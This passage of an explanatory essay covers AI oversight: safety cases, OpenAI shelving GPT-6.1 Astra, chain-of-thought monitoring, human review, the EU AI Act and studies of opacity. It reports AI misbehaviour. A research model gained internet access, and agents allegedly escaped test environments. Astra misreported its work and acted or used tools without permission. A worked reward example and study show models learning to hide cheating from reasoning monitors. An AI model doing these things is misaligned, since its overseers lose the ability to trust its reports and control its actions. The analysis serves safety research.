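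One possible reason for such surprises is that models behave differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a study of how agents' behaviour differs between safety tests and production, and how that difference relates to the way models interpret a test's purpose. Testing models on replayed real work may reduce the difference, because the test then resembles the job.

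Before a public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, publishes results in a document called a system card, and reviews alerts raised during staff use. Outside groups also test its most capable models.

The review process depends on developers being able to stop a model as well as detect a problem. On 20 September 2026, monitors noticed within 15 minutes that a research model had gained limited internet access, but OpenAI took more than two hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

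### What would a safety case have to show?

Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants have to argue in writing that their designs are safe. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that laboratories have structured safety documents before they continue any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, which OpenAI describes as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. It calls them an "aspirational north star", so it does not claim to have reached that standard.

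A safety case can support the use of a model that nobody can explain. For example, a developer might argue that a model in training cannot reach the internet because three barriers block it: a sandbox that restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary. OpenAI uses all three and has teams of its strongest models try to break through them. Their failures to do so are evidence that the model in training cannot reach the internet, even if nobody can say how it works.

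The risk of all the barriers failing together depends heavily on whether they are independent. If each of three barriers fails independently in one attempt out of 100, all three fail together in one attempt out of a million. But if one shared setting disables all three in one attempt out of 1,000, the combined risk is about a thousand times higher. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, but it did not claim that its environments were impossible to breach. EconoTimes also reported that California had sued the company, alleging that its agents had escaped from testing environments at least 80 times.

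OpenAI says that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Engineers can measure how often an aircraft part fails over thousands of flights and use that rate for the next aircraft with the same part. A new model has no such record, and the previous model's inability to break through a barrier is weak evidence that a more capable one will be unable to.

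A laboratory that requires more evidence must also accept delays. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced tighter safeguards and slower development. The company held back some large training runs while it set stricter requirements, and restarted the one it had paused on 28 August.

For now, OpenAI judges most of this evidence itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group can review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) examine OpenAI's models and safeguards. The pilot's protocols cover on-site work, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Such access could let outsiders question a safety case early enough to affect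 a release.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

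Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), it was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also carried out tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Persistence may have been the source of both the model's strengths and its faults. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. In the simulated shop, an agent that tried another search after finding no graphics cards did better than those that gave up. The same persistence would have been a serious fault if the agent had met a locked database and looked for another way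 in, but a test that counts only completed tasks would count both behaviours as successes if they completed the task.

The decision is the clearest sign that OpenAI kept its 2025 promise. At the time of the GPT-4o update, it used evaluations of deception mainly to track progress and did not usually block a launch because of them. Seventeen months later, deception was one of its main reasons for shelving a flagship model. But "didn't quite" suggests a narrow miss, and outsiders cannot tell how strict the standard was without the scores and the threshold. Zeff calls such decisions rare among major developers. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

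### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which developers call a chain of thought. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so it can use the text to work through a long problem. Laboratories can also read the text. OpenAI describes monitoring everything GPT-6 Astra does on a task, including this reasoning. Cheating is easier to catch when the model has written that it intends to cheat. OpenAI checks how easy each model is to monitor, both during training and before release.

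The text is still only an output. Nothing guarantees that it mentions everything that affected the answer, and training can make it less informative. Suppose an agent has to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests, and it can take a shortcut by editing the tests. If developers penalise any reasoning that mentions the shortcut, the reward becomes

reward = task score − c × m

where m is 1 if the reasoning mentions the shortcut and 0 if it does not, and c is the size of the penalty. Say the shortcut always scores 1, honest repairs score 0.6 on average, and c is 0.5. An openly discussed shortcut then earns 0.5, an honest repair 0.6 and an unmentioned shortcut 1. Training will favour the unmentioned shortcut, which is the hardest for a monitor to detect.

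Researchers at OpenAI observed this effect in an experiment (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). They trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a second model, which read its written reasoning, detected an intention to cheat. With enough training, the model learned to hide its intentions and still cheated often. Anyone who counted only the open admissions would have thought that the cheating had largely stopped. The researchers therefore advise against putting strong pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can instead penalise the cheating itself. In the example, ordinary code could check whether the agent had changed the test files.

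Even a laboratory that never penalises written reasoning could gradually lose it as a source of evidence if models come to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that written reasoning might become less informative as developers change how they train and build models. OpenAI has also studied how training and architecture affect whether the reasoning is useful for oversight.

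### Looking inside the network

Laboratories can also monitor the numbers that a network computes as it runs. OpenAI's list of research includes classifiers that use a model's internal activity to help detect and interrupt forbidden behaviour in real time. The simplest such classifier would use the same formula as the spam filter, with the network's internal values in place of word counts. Developers would train its weights on examples of forbidden and permitted behaviour. The classifier could then raise an alarm even if the model's written reasoning contained nothing suspicious.

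Such a classifier can be useful without explaining the network, but it may learn a coincidence in its training examples, as the chest X-ray model did with the word "portable". False alarms are also a bigger problem here than with sepsis, because harmful actions are much rarer. If 100 of 10 million actions are harmful, and a classifier catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the rest, only about one alarm in 112 will be real. Stopping the model at every alarm would interrupt a lot of legitimate work, so another model or a person has to check the alarms.

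Researchers are still far from fully explaining a large model. Gao and colleagues needed about a day to trace a trivial mechanism in a small network they had built to be readable. The reasons Jain gave for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra concerned its behavior in tests. For release decisions, research on model internals currently seems more useful as a further way to monitor models than as a way to certify them as safe.

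## Can a human reviewer catch what the model gets wrong?

An alarm from a monitoring classifier, a doubtful filing at the Danish agency and a letter drafted by a language model all go to a person for review. In this arrangement, called a human in the loop, someone must check or approve what the model proposes. The Danish case workers could look for a signature, but most reviewers have no check that quick. Some of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees relied on a human override to make a biased model safe, so it matters how often reviewers catch mistakes.

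### Three radiology departments

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital, spending more than 500 hours over ten months watching diagnoses of lung cancer, breast cancer and bone age. Each type of diagnosis was done in a different department, using neural networks that had performed well in published tests but whose results came without explanations. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result, and in most cases the two differed.

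Only the lung radiologists regularly used the tool's results in their diagnoses. When it marked a spot they had not, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the CT scan, changed the contrast and compared the scan with older ones. A blood vessel continues from slice to slice, while a nodule stops abruptly, so they could often tell from the scan whether the tool was right. Lebovitz and colleagues call such steps *interrogation practices*, meaning ways in which experts relate a tool's results to their own judgments. One radiologist examined three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. The radiologist learned more about the three spots without knowing how the network worked.

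The breast radiologists each read images from more than 100 patients on a typical day, spending less than three minutes on each patient. They glanced at the tool's extra marks and usually dismissed them as false positives. "I blow so many things off," said one. When the tool didn't mark an area that worried them, they disregarded the missing mark too. If the tool disagreed with a radiologist on 70 of 100 patients, and a proper look took two more minutes each time, that would add 2 hours and 20 minutes to the day.

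Radiologists judge bone age by comparing an X-ray of a child's hand with textbook pictures for each year of age. They found this fairly easy until an AI tool began giving answers like "11 years 8 months", which were more precise than any they could give themselves. To check these answers, they could only look again at the same X-ray and the same book. One radiologist put a child between 8 and 9, saw that the tool's estimate was nearly 10, looked again and stayed with 8 or 9. Software existed that could show which parts of the X-ray had most affected the result, but the hospital had not installed it.

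Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things encouraged interrogation. The lung tool helped with a task the radiologists found hard, spotting small nodules among hundreds of similar white circles. CT scans offered many more views than a single X-ray. All the departments were busy, but the pressure was greatest in breast imaging. The explanation is plausible, but the departments differed in all of these ways at once, so three cases can't show which difference mattered most.

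The study also can't show which department made better diagnoses, because the hospital lacked full information on what later happened to patients. Ignoring a tool that raises many false alarms may be sensible. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged from the new images that it was benign. The tool may have been right not to mark it, but nobody could be sure without long-term follow-up. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that a human in the loop who does not engage with a tool is close to plain automation. That describes a reviewer who accepts all of the tool's results, but a reviewer who ignores them is closer to working without the tool.

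### Following wrong advice

Experiments have more often found that reviewers accept too much. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a rating suggested by a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

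| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated, and few hospitals would knowingly use a tool that was wrong 30 per cent of the time. The figures may also exaggerate the harm of bad advice compared with no advice, because the correct suggestions may have raised accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did compare bad advice with no advice, and wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the professionals' baseline.

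People also defer more when disagreeing takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on annotations with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they thought well of AI.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's advice seems to help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public each identified something, then received an AI recommendation and could change their answer. They switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0 per cent of cases in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other. These rates can't be compared with the mammogram results because the tasks were too different, and they leave out errors that people miss because the AI doesn't mention them. But *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026)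 cites an earlier experiment in which deciding first reduced over-reliance, although participants preferred designs that didn't require it. The hospital's radiologists also decided first, which may partly explain why so many kept their own opinion.

Advice can change how people judge without changing how often they are right. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the readiness to say yes. If H is the share of faulty cases that a reviewer flags and F is the share of sound cases flagged by mistake, then

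ability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Say a reviewer flags 70 per cent of faulty cases and 10 per cent of sound ones, and after seeing recommendations flags 85 and 22 per cent. The reviewer's ability is the same in both situations, about 1.8, and accuracy on an equal mix of cases barely moves, from 80 to 81.5 per cent. But the threshold has dropped from 0.38 to −0.13, and more than twice as many sound cases now get flagged. In the experiment, participants without recommendations wanted strong evidence before they said yes, and recommendations lowered that threshold. Experts were better at telling cases apart, but their thresholds shifted just as novices' did.

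A reviewer can also do harm by changing output that was correct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test should measure how well people catch errors together with how well they leave correct output alone. If e is the model's error rate, k the share of errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, then review reduces the number of errors only if

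e × k > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of these removes 12 errors, but if the same reviewer changes 3 per cent of the 980 correct answers to wrong ones, that adds about 29. The total rises from 20 errors to 37. To reduce the total, the reviewer would have to change fewer than about 1.2 per cent of the correct answers, and the limit gets stricter as the model improves. The total number of errors is not always the right measure, since a hospital may accept several unnecessary scans to avoid missing one cancer.

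### What does a reviewer need?

Time is the easiest condition to check. A reviewer who must approve 400 letters in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If comparing a letter with the case file takes five minutes, the reviewer can properly check only 96, and approval of the other 304 gives very little assurance that they are correct. The organisation then has to hire more reviewers, check a sample or send fewer letters.

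More time would not have helped the bone-age radiologists much, because they had no independent evidence. Evidence is independent if the model has not shaped it. Examples are the older CT scans in the lung department and a second opinion from someone who hasn't seen the first. Galsgaard and Buch, in *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, describe Danish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read the same images without knowing each other's conclusion. The model's explanation is a poor substitute for independent evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

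Reviewers also need enough skill to judge the evidence, including skill specific to the tool. Galsgaard and Buch observed and interviewed 14 staff at two Danish hospitals in 2022 and 2023, and concluded that staff were developing a new kind of expertise in knowing when to trust, question or override an AI. Observation and interviews can show that people form such habits, but not whether they override the AI in the right cases.

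A skilled reviewer may still approve a bad output if rejecting it would count against them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling reviewers clearly that they may override a system, and ensuring that doing so does not damage their careers where managers measure throughput. If a manager ranks staff by files closed, each rejection lowers the reviewer's rank. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites the researcher Ben Green's argument that human oversight of government algorithms is in practice a rubber stamp. The Danish case workers had more real authority than most reviewers because they could mute a model.

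Feedback on past errors is probably the condition that organisations most easily overlook, because a missed error often produces no complaint. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests planting known errors, or "canaries", in the output to see whether reviewers notice. Planted errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones get through. Suppose a team plants 100 errors in a month's letters and the reviewers catch 70 of them. If they also caught 35 real errors, those were probably about 70 per cent of the total, which means there were about 50 real errors and about 15 went out. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Before the letters go out, the team also has to remove the 30 planted errors that the reviewers missed.

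### A healthcare platform written by agents

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman who was in charge of a software platform but could not review its code at all. Coding agents wrote the platform, which a US healthcare practice used for notes, scheduling and payroll, and she had no formal training in software engineering. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and checked her account against six months of project records where they could.

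She developed the following routine by trial and error:

1. She describes a feature, and approves or revises the agent's plan for it.
2. The agent writes the code, which must pass the project's tests.
3. Another agent, which has not seen the first one's conversation, reviews the change.
4. She tries the result on a private copy of the platform.
5. If she is satisfied, she approves its release.

She could also start new agents to audit wider parts of the system. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question, without showing any model the others' answers.

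This worked well for features she could try out herself. The clearest failures were in things she could not see. Several of the platform's backup monitors checked that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A separate report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 15 of 20 checks pass, one fails and four never run, such a report shows a pass rate of 94 per cent (15 of 16), although only 75 per cent of the checks have passed.

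In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and disrupted the platform by repeatedly trying to repair it. If the monitor had only been able to send alerts, the error would have wasted a few minutes of somebody's time.

Ferris and Bonilla describe how the operator came to look for these faults, though not who first noticed each one. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told them. The project checked its tests by recreating a failure and confirming that the test then failed. After each confirmed fault, an agent searched for similar ones elsewhere, and some faults led to new tests. For backups, the equivalent would be to restore the latest copy on a spare machine and open a few records.

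Ferris and Bonilla also compared the project's checks with four outside sets of security guidance that it had not consulted when it built them. The checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is a good result for someone without training, but it measures coverage, not whether the checks worked. The reviewing agents were Claude models, like the agent that wrote the code, so they could have the same blind spots. The paper does not report how many faults they missed.

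Permissions and approvals kept the operator in control more reliably than any of the monitors did. The coding agents could not reach the practice's real data, no change went live without her approval, and she decided which lessons the agents kept for later sessions. None of these limits required her to read code. Her approval was less useful for backups, where she had to rely on the same monitors that had misled her. This evidence comes from one project, and she both helped design the controls and was the main witness to how they worked. Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that the platform was secure or that it had fewer defects than one built another way.

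### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues think that using agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and it asks for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. Users also get less practice at the work the agent does, so they become less able to recognise a mistake. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar problem an irony of automation. As a machine does more of the work, its operators become less prepared for the rare occasions when they have to step in.

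Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train on them, an agent may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve quickly. That would make later reviews even more superficial.

The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. For loss of skill, Ferris and Bonilla cite an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the program without the agent. Much of the other evidence comes from users' own reports or from different activities, such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk, not as something they have observed.

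Their remedies include having reviewers record their own view first, showing them a finished unit of work instead of every step, and rotating them between tasks. They also want people to regularly do some of the work without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. They acknowledge that tracking how fast people review, or how often they disagree, is a form of workplace surveillance.

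One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Anthropic's data on its programming agent offer some support. Experienced users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often, though the data do not show whether those interruptions caught serious errors. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They also reject the idea that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has yet demonstrated such models. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model that acted without permission suggests that they are right for now.

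Nobody has to review everything an agent does. An organisation can restrict what the agent may do, use ordinary code to check whatever code can check, and have people review only the few decisions that cannot be undone. If an agent performs 500 actions a day and four are irreversible, roughly the proportion Anthropic found, carefully reviewing every action for ten minutes would take 83 hours. Reviewing only those four would take 40 minutes. The healthcare operator worked in much the same way.

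Mitchell and colleagues would accept much of this, and their own remedies include limits on what agents may do without approval and automatic checks before human review. But the reply does not refute their argument. A series of reversible actions can still add up to serious harm, and someone has to correctly identify which actions are irreversible. The automatic checks may fail silently, as one of the healthcare platform's audits did. And the person who makes the four decisions still needs the skills that Mitchell and colleagues expect to fade.

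### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives software that sorts job applicants' CVs, credit scoring and the scoring of exams as examples. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

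- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar

For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

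The organisation that uses the system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls, generally for at least six months. Support could include enough time and independent evidence, but these articles do not specify this. They also do not require anyone to tell reviewers which of their past decisions were wrong.

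*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that because the law focuses on providers, it does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The experiments support this criticism. People corrected fewer errors when corrections took more effort, and a warning about bias would not make corrections easier. A bank could train its staff to be aware of automation bias and still give them 72 seconds for each case.

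None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool that a private employer put into service in November 2027 would therefore never come under the oversight duty if its design never changed significantly.

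Delays in writing technical standards were one reason for the postponement. Companies that follow the official standards can presume they comply with the corresponding parts of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. The others are still in development, so a company preparing for the oversight duty has to work out for itself how much time, evidence and training its reviewers need.

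## Is opacity a property of the model or something people produce?

If a company gives the people who check a model's output more time, evidence and training, and they then find the unchanged model easier to follow, some of its opacity must have come from how the company organised their work. Many ethnographers go further and argue that people keep producing opacity through their habits, their division of labour and the questions they stop asking.

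*Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) explains this view with an example from a laboratory study by Latour and Steve Woolgar. Scientists normally trust the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that helps them identify what a sample contains. If a reading is wildly unexpected, either the instrument is faulty or they have discovered something, and they have to investigate a machine they had taken for granted. Nothing inside the spectrometer has changed, so Geiger and colleagues treat black-boxing as a matter of people's attitude to a system. They call opening the box "a gestalt shift", a sudden change in how people see the same thing. They don't think black-boxing is always harmful, but they want to know who may doubt a result and who has to accept it.

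But scientists who doubt a spectrometer can also take it apart or ask its designers. An engineer who doubts a neural network can test it on known cases, but usually can't find out why it gave a particular answer. Both investigations start when someone's attitude to the machine changes, but how much they can learn depends partly on the machine.

The claim that people produce opacity can mean at least three things:

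- People decide how much opacity matters.
- People distribute opacity, so that some of them can follow a system and others cannot.
- People create opacity, so that it would disappear if they acted differently.

The evidence for these claims varies a good deal. Someone can accept that people decide how much opacity matters and still deny that they create it.

### Deciding how much it matters

Seaver's *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* describes a programmer called Brad at the music recommendation company Whisper. Brad's team built software that generates an endless playlist of music similar to a given song or artist. Brad changed how much weight the software gave to features such as popularity and tempo, then listened to the result. If it sounded good, a teammate listened, then the whole team and its product manager, then the rest of the company and small groups of users. Everyone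 else got the new version only after that. At each stage, somebody could reject it because a song seemed out of place or because users listened less.

Seaver concludes that there is "no such thing as an algorithmic decision", because each one depends on people who chose the data, the acceptable error rate and what counts as a good recommendation. Brad's colleagues needed to agree that the playlist was good, which they could do without knowing exactly why one song followed another.

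Another of Seaver's examples is less favourable to this conclusion. In 2015 the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled a picture of him and a friend, who are both African American, as containing gorillas. A Google manager replied within hours, and the label was gone by the next day. Seaver rightly argues that nobody can explain this change without talking about the people who made it. However, Seaver adds in a note that, according to a later report in Wired, the engineers had blocked the system from labelling most nonhuman primates. They had decided that the error was intolerable and kept users from seeing it again. But blocking a label does not correct what a network has learned about faces. Seaver does not report why the engineers chose this solution, though one would expect it from people who could control the system's outputs more easily than its classifications.

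The Danish Business Authority also decided how much opacity mattered when it accepted a neural network for finding signatures but wanted a more readable model for fraud. The claim that people make such decisions has very strong evidence, and it is the most modest of the three claims because it assumes that the model is opaque.

### Who can see what?

*The ethnographer and the algorithm* (Christin, 2020) proposes three ways to study algorithms without looking inside them. *Refraction* means studying what changes when an algorithm enters an organisation. In US and French newsrooms, for example, some journalists dismissed audience figures as "vanity metrics", while others welcomed them as a form of democratic feedback. *Comparison* means examining the tools of different fields side by side. *Triangulation* means using algorithms to help gather evidence. For a study of YouTube channels that cover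 quarrels between celebrities, Christin and a colleague contacted relevant creators whom YouTube, Twitter and Instagram recommended.

Christin compared police departments with criminal courts and found that police officers did not consider their predictive software particularly opaque, whereas legal professionals often found the risk scores used in court deeply mysterious. This difference may be partly due to the tools themselves. The police software gathered data about possible crimes and suspects, while the courts' tools sorted defendants into categories of risk, and Christin acknowledges that they were not equally opaque. Anthony's study of an investment bank is better evidence that people produce opacity, because groups within one bank understood their analytical tools to different degrees depending on how they divided the work.

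People can also gain access to a system they could not follow before. *Sensemaking Practices in the Everyday Work of AI/ML Software Engineering* (Wolf and Paine, 2020) draws on fieldwork that began in 2017 at a large global technology company. In one project, 13 developers tried a tool for finding "poison" (examples that someone has deliberately tampered with) in a model's training data. The tool records the values each example produces in the last hidden layer of a neural network, sorts the examples into two groups by those values, and flags a group as suspicious if it is much smaller than the other.

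The developers understood the general method but still had questions. Frank wanted to know how the tool decided whether the groups were about the same size. Angie wondered why it used only the last layer. Laverne asked what would happen if the data contained as much poison as clean material. With 50 tampered examples in 1,000, the groups might contain 950 and 50, and the small one would stand out. With 500, the groups would be equal and the tool would not flag the data. She could spot this weakness without explaining any of the network's weights because it came from an assumption made by the tool's designers.

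Another developer, Xavier, had just joined a team and could not get a teammate's code to run, although both used Keras, a free software library for building neural networks. Xavier spent several days searching online and trying fixes, then complained about the problem aloud in a shared workspace. A colleague there had the answer, and asked which version of Keras it was because the latest release had caused a lot of problems.

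These developers gained access to a system through continuing effort, and they could lose it when a library changed or a colleague left. This supports the claim that people distribute opacity. It is weaker evidence about the models themselves, because Laverne and Xavier learned about a tool's design and a software version, and neither had to find out why a network produced a particular output.

### When is a bacterial colony worth seeing?

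A dispute over a medical imaging system shows in more detail what people can settle without explaining the system's network. Yrivarren and Domènech's *What is Worth Seeing?* reports on seven months of fieldwork at a European company that automates microbiology laboratories. Yrivarren spent three days a week there, mostly with a team of ten young developers.

The system's camera photographed the plates on which a laboratory grows bacteria from patients' samples. Neural networks found and classified the colonies in the pictures. Written if–then rules then sorted the plates into folders for technicians to confirm. People could read and edit the rules, but not the networks.

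One client used plates with two different surfaces, and white colonies hardly showed on the opaque one. None of the company's algorithms could handle this, so it trained a new network. It then compared the system's results on past plates with those the laboratory's technicians had recorded. The system had found microcolonies, specks about 0.1 millimetres across, on some plates the technicians had marked negative. On other plates, it had found them beside a larger growth that seemed to have taken all the technicians' attention. The recorded results don't show whether the technicians missed the specks or saw them and thought they were unimportant.

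Like the strange reading from the spectrometer, this result made people re-examine something they had taken for granted. The developers were confident that the specks were real and offered the laboratory three options. It could have the system ignore microcolonies below some threshold and call the plate negative, have it put such plates in a folder with a name like "Not Significant Growth", or accept the results as they stood. The imaging team's manager told Yrivarren, "No one pays attention to those unfortunate beasts," and would have been happy to ignore the specks, as other laboratories did.

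The developers wanted to discuss only the rules, and they kept repeating in their slides that the software could detect microcolonies. The laboratory's staff wanted to discuss more than that. Their manager suggested that the problem might be the incubation time, not the rule, and refused to approve anything based on a picture in a presentation. "We want to have the plates in our hands," the manager said. The laboratory's engineer asked what exactly a microcolony was. A young developer began, "A microcolony is a small colony", and the laboratory's staff laughed. The developer then gave the size and colour that the software looked for.

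The engineer also objected that the system counted the colonies on both sides of the plate but classified them by form on only one. The laboratory judged both sides by the same criteria, and the engineer asked how else anyone could tell whether a sample contained a mixture of bacteria.

Yrivarren and Domènech call this questioning *image reversibility*, meaning that the staff traced an image back to the conditions that had produced it. The developers could answer the question about size and colour as soon as somebody asked. They had more trouble learning the laboratory's rules, because its staff had never put many of them into words. The technicians had supplied the results the company used to judge the system, but only the manager and the engineer represented the laboratory in the meetings. When developers needed a general rule, they usually asked the head of a laboratory or a senior microbiologist,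 whose answers they considered more objective. In Geiger and colleagues' terms, only the senior staff got to be sceptical.

A year later the laboratory accepted the company's original suggestion and switched to clear plates, probably because the leaders who had been negotiating had been replaced. The company changed the lighting and the algorithm to suit, and the two sides agreed on a revised rule. For a plate with six microcolonies, the two versions give these results:

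| What else is on the plate | Earlier rule | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Treat the microcolonies as a separate group | Discard them |
| A predominant growth, such as *Enterococcus* | Disregard them | Send the plate for review |

Yrivarren and Domènech write that the revision made microcolonies more likely to count, whether alone or beside a larger growth. As they word the two rules, this is true only of microcolonies beside a larger growth. The numerical limit did not change, since "fewer than ten" and "nine or less" are the same, and a few microcolonies on their own were kept before the revision but discarded after it.

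In this case people decided how much a detection mattered and passed some knowledge from one organisation to the other. They reached an agreement without anyone explaining why the network marked a particular speck as a colony. The study can't show that the final rule was medically better, because it followed the negotiation rather than the patients.

### Choices that later look like facts

People most clearly create opacity when they make a choice and keep no record of it. Lee (2025), in *The practices and politics of machine learning*, offers a field guide to four moments at which technical work becomes political choice, in the sense that it affects how a system classifies people and things:

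- *Feature extraction*, when developers select which aspects of the world to measure
- *Vectorization*, when they turn people or things into lists of numbers that a model can compare
- *Clustering*, when they sort those lists into groups
- *Data drift*, when someone has to decide whether the past is still a good guide

Harper and Randall observe that engineers sometimes took years to extract features, but that people now almost take the results for granted.

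A small example of vectorization shows how much can depend on a choice that looks trivial. Suppose a lender wants to find the past customer who most resembles an applicant, and measures the distance between two people as

d = √[(difference in age)² + (difference in income)²]

The applicant is 30 and earns $40,000. Customer A is 31 and earns $46,000, while customer B is 45 and earns $41,000. If the lender enters income in thousands of dollars, A is at a distance of about 6 from the applicant and B at about 15, so A is closer. If the lender enters income in dollars, the distances are about 6,000 for A and 1,000 for B, so B is closer. If A repaid a loan and B did not, the choice of unit could decide whether the applicant gets a loan.

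Anyone who reads the relevant line of code can understand this. But unless the team adds a sentence of documentation explaining why it chose the unit, its successors will inherit a model whose measure of similarity nobody can justify.

Geiger and colleagues found the same kind of gap in published research. They examined papers that used machine learning to classify tweets, drawn from a pool of 494 preprints and a separate sample of 29 papers from a database of published work. They noted whether each paper reported who had labelled the training examples, what instructions the labellers received, and whether several of them had labelled the same items independently. Reporting varied widely, and for some questions "no information" was one of the most common results. The researchers who built the classifiers must often have known who did the labelling, but readers could not find out because nobody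 had written it down. The study covers only what the papers reported, so the labelling itself may have been better than the reporting suggests.

### Is the algorithm the hard part?

*The Stack Inversion* (2024) argues that researchers suffer from "algo-centrism", paying too much attention to algorithms and too little to everything algorithms depend on. It draws on 182 interviews with people in securities trading and investment management in the United States and Europe. Programmers call the layers of a computer system its stack. In a trading firm, these might include market data, software libraries, a model, the program that places orders and the machines that run them. The article finds opacities and dependencies in and around the whole system, and recommends studying how people put the layers together.

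Xavier's trouble with Keras is a minor example of a problem in the stack but outside the model. A more serious example is the three faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025, none of which was in the model's weights. Some layers of the stack also belong to people outside the firm that uses them. *Stack Bricolage and Infrastructural Impermanence in Financial Machine-learning Modelling*, which draws on 44 interviews, describes how financial firms have come to rely more on open-source tools. A firm may have little say over when such a tool changes.

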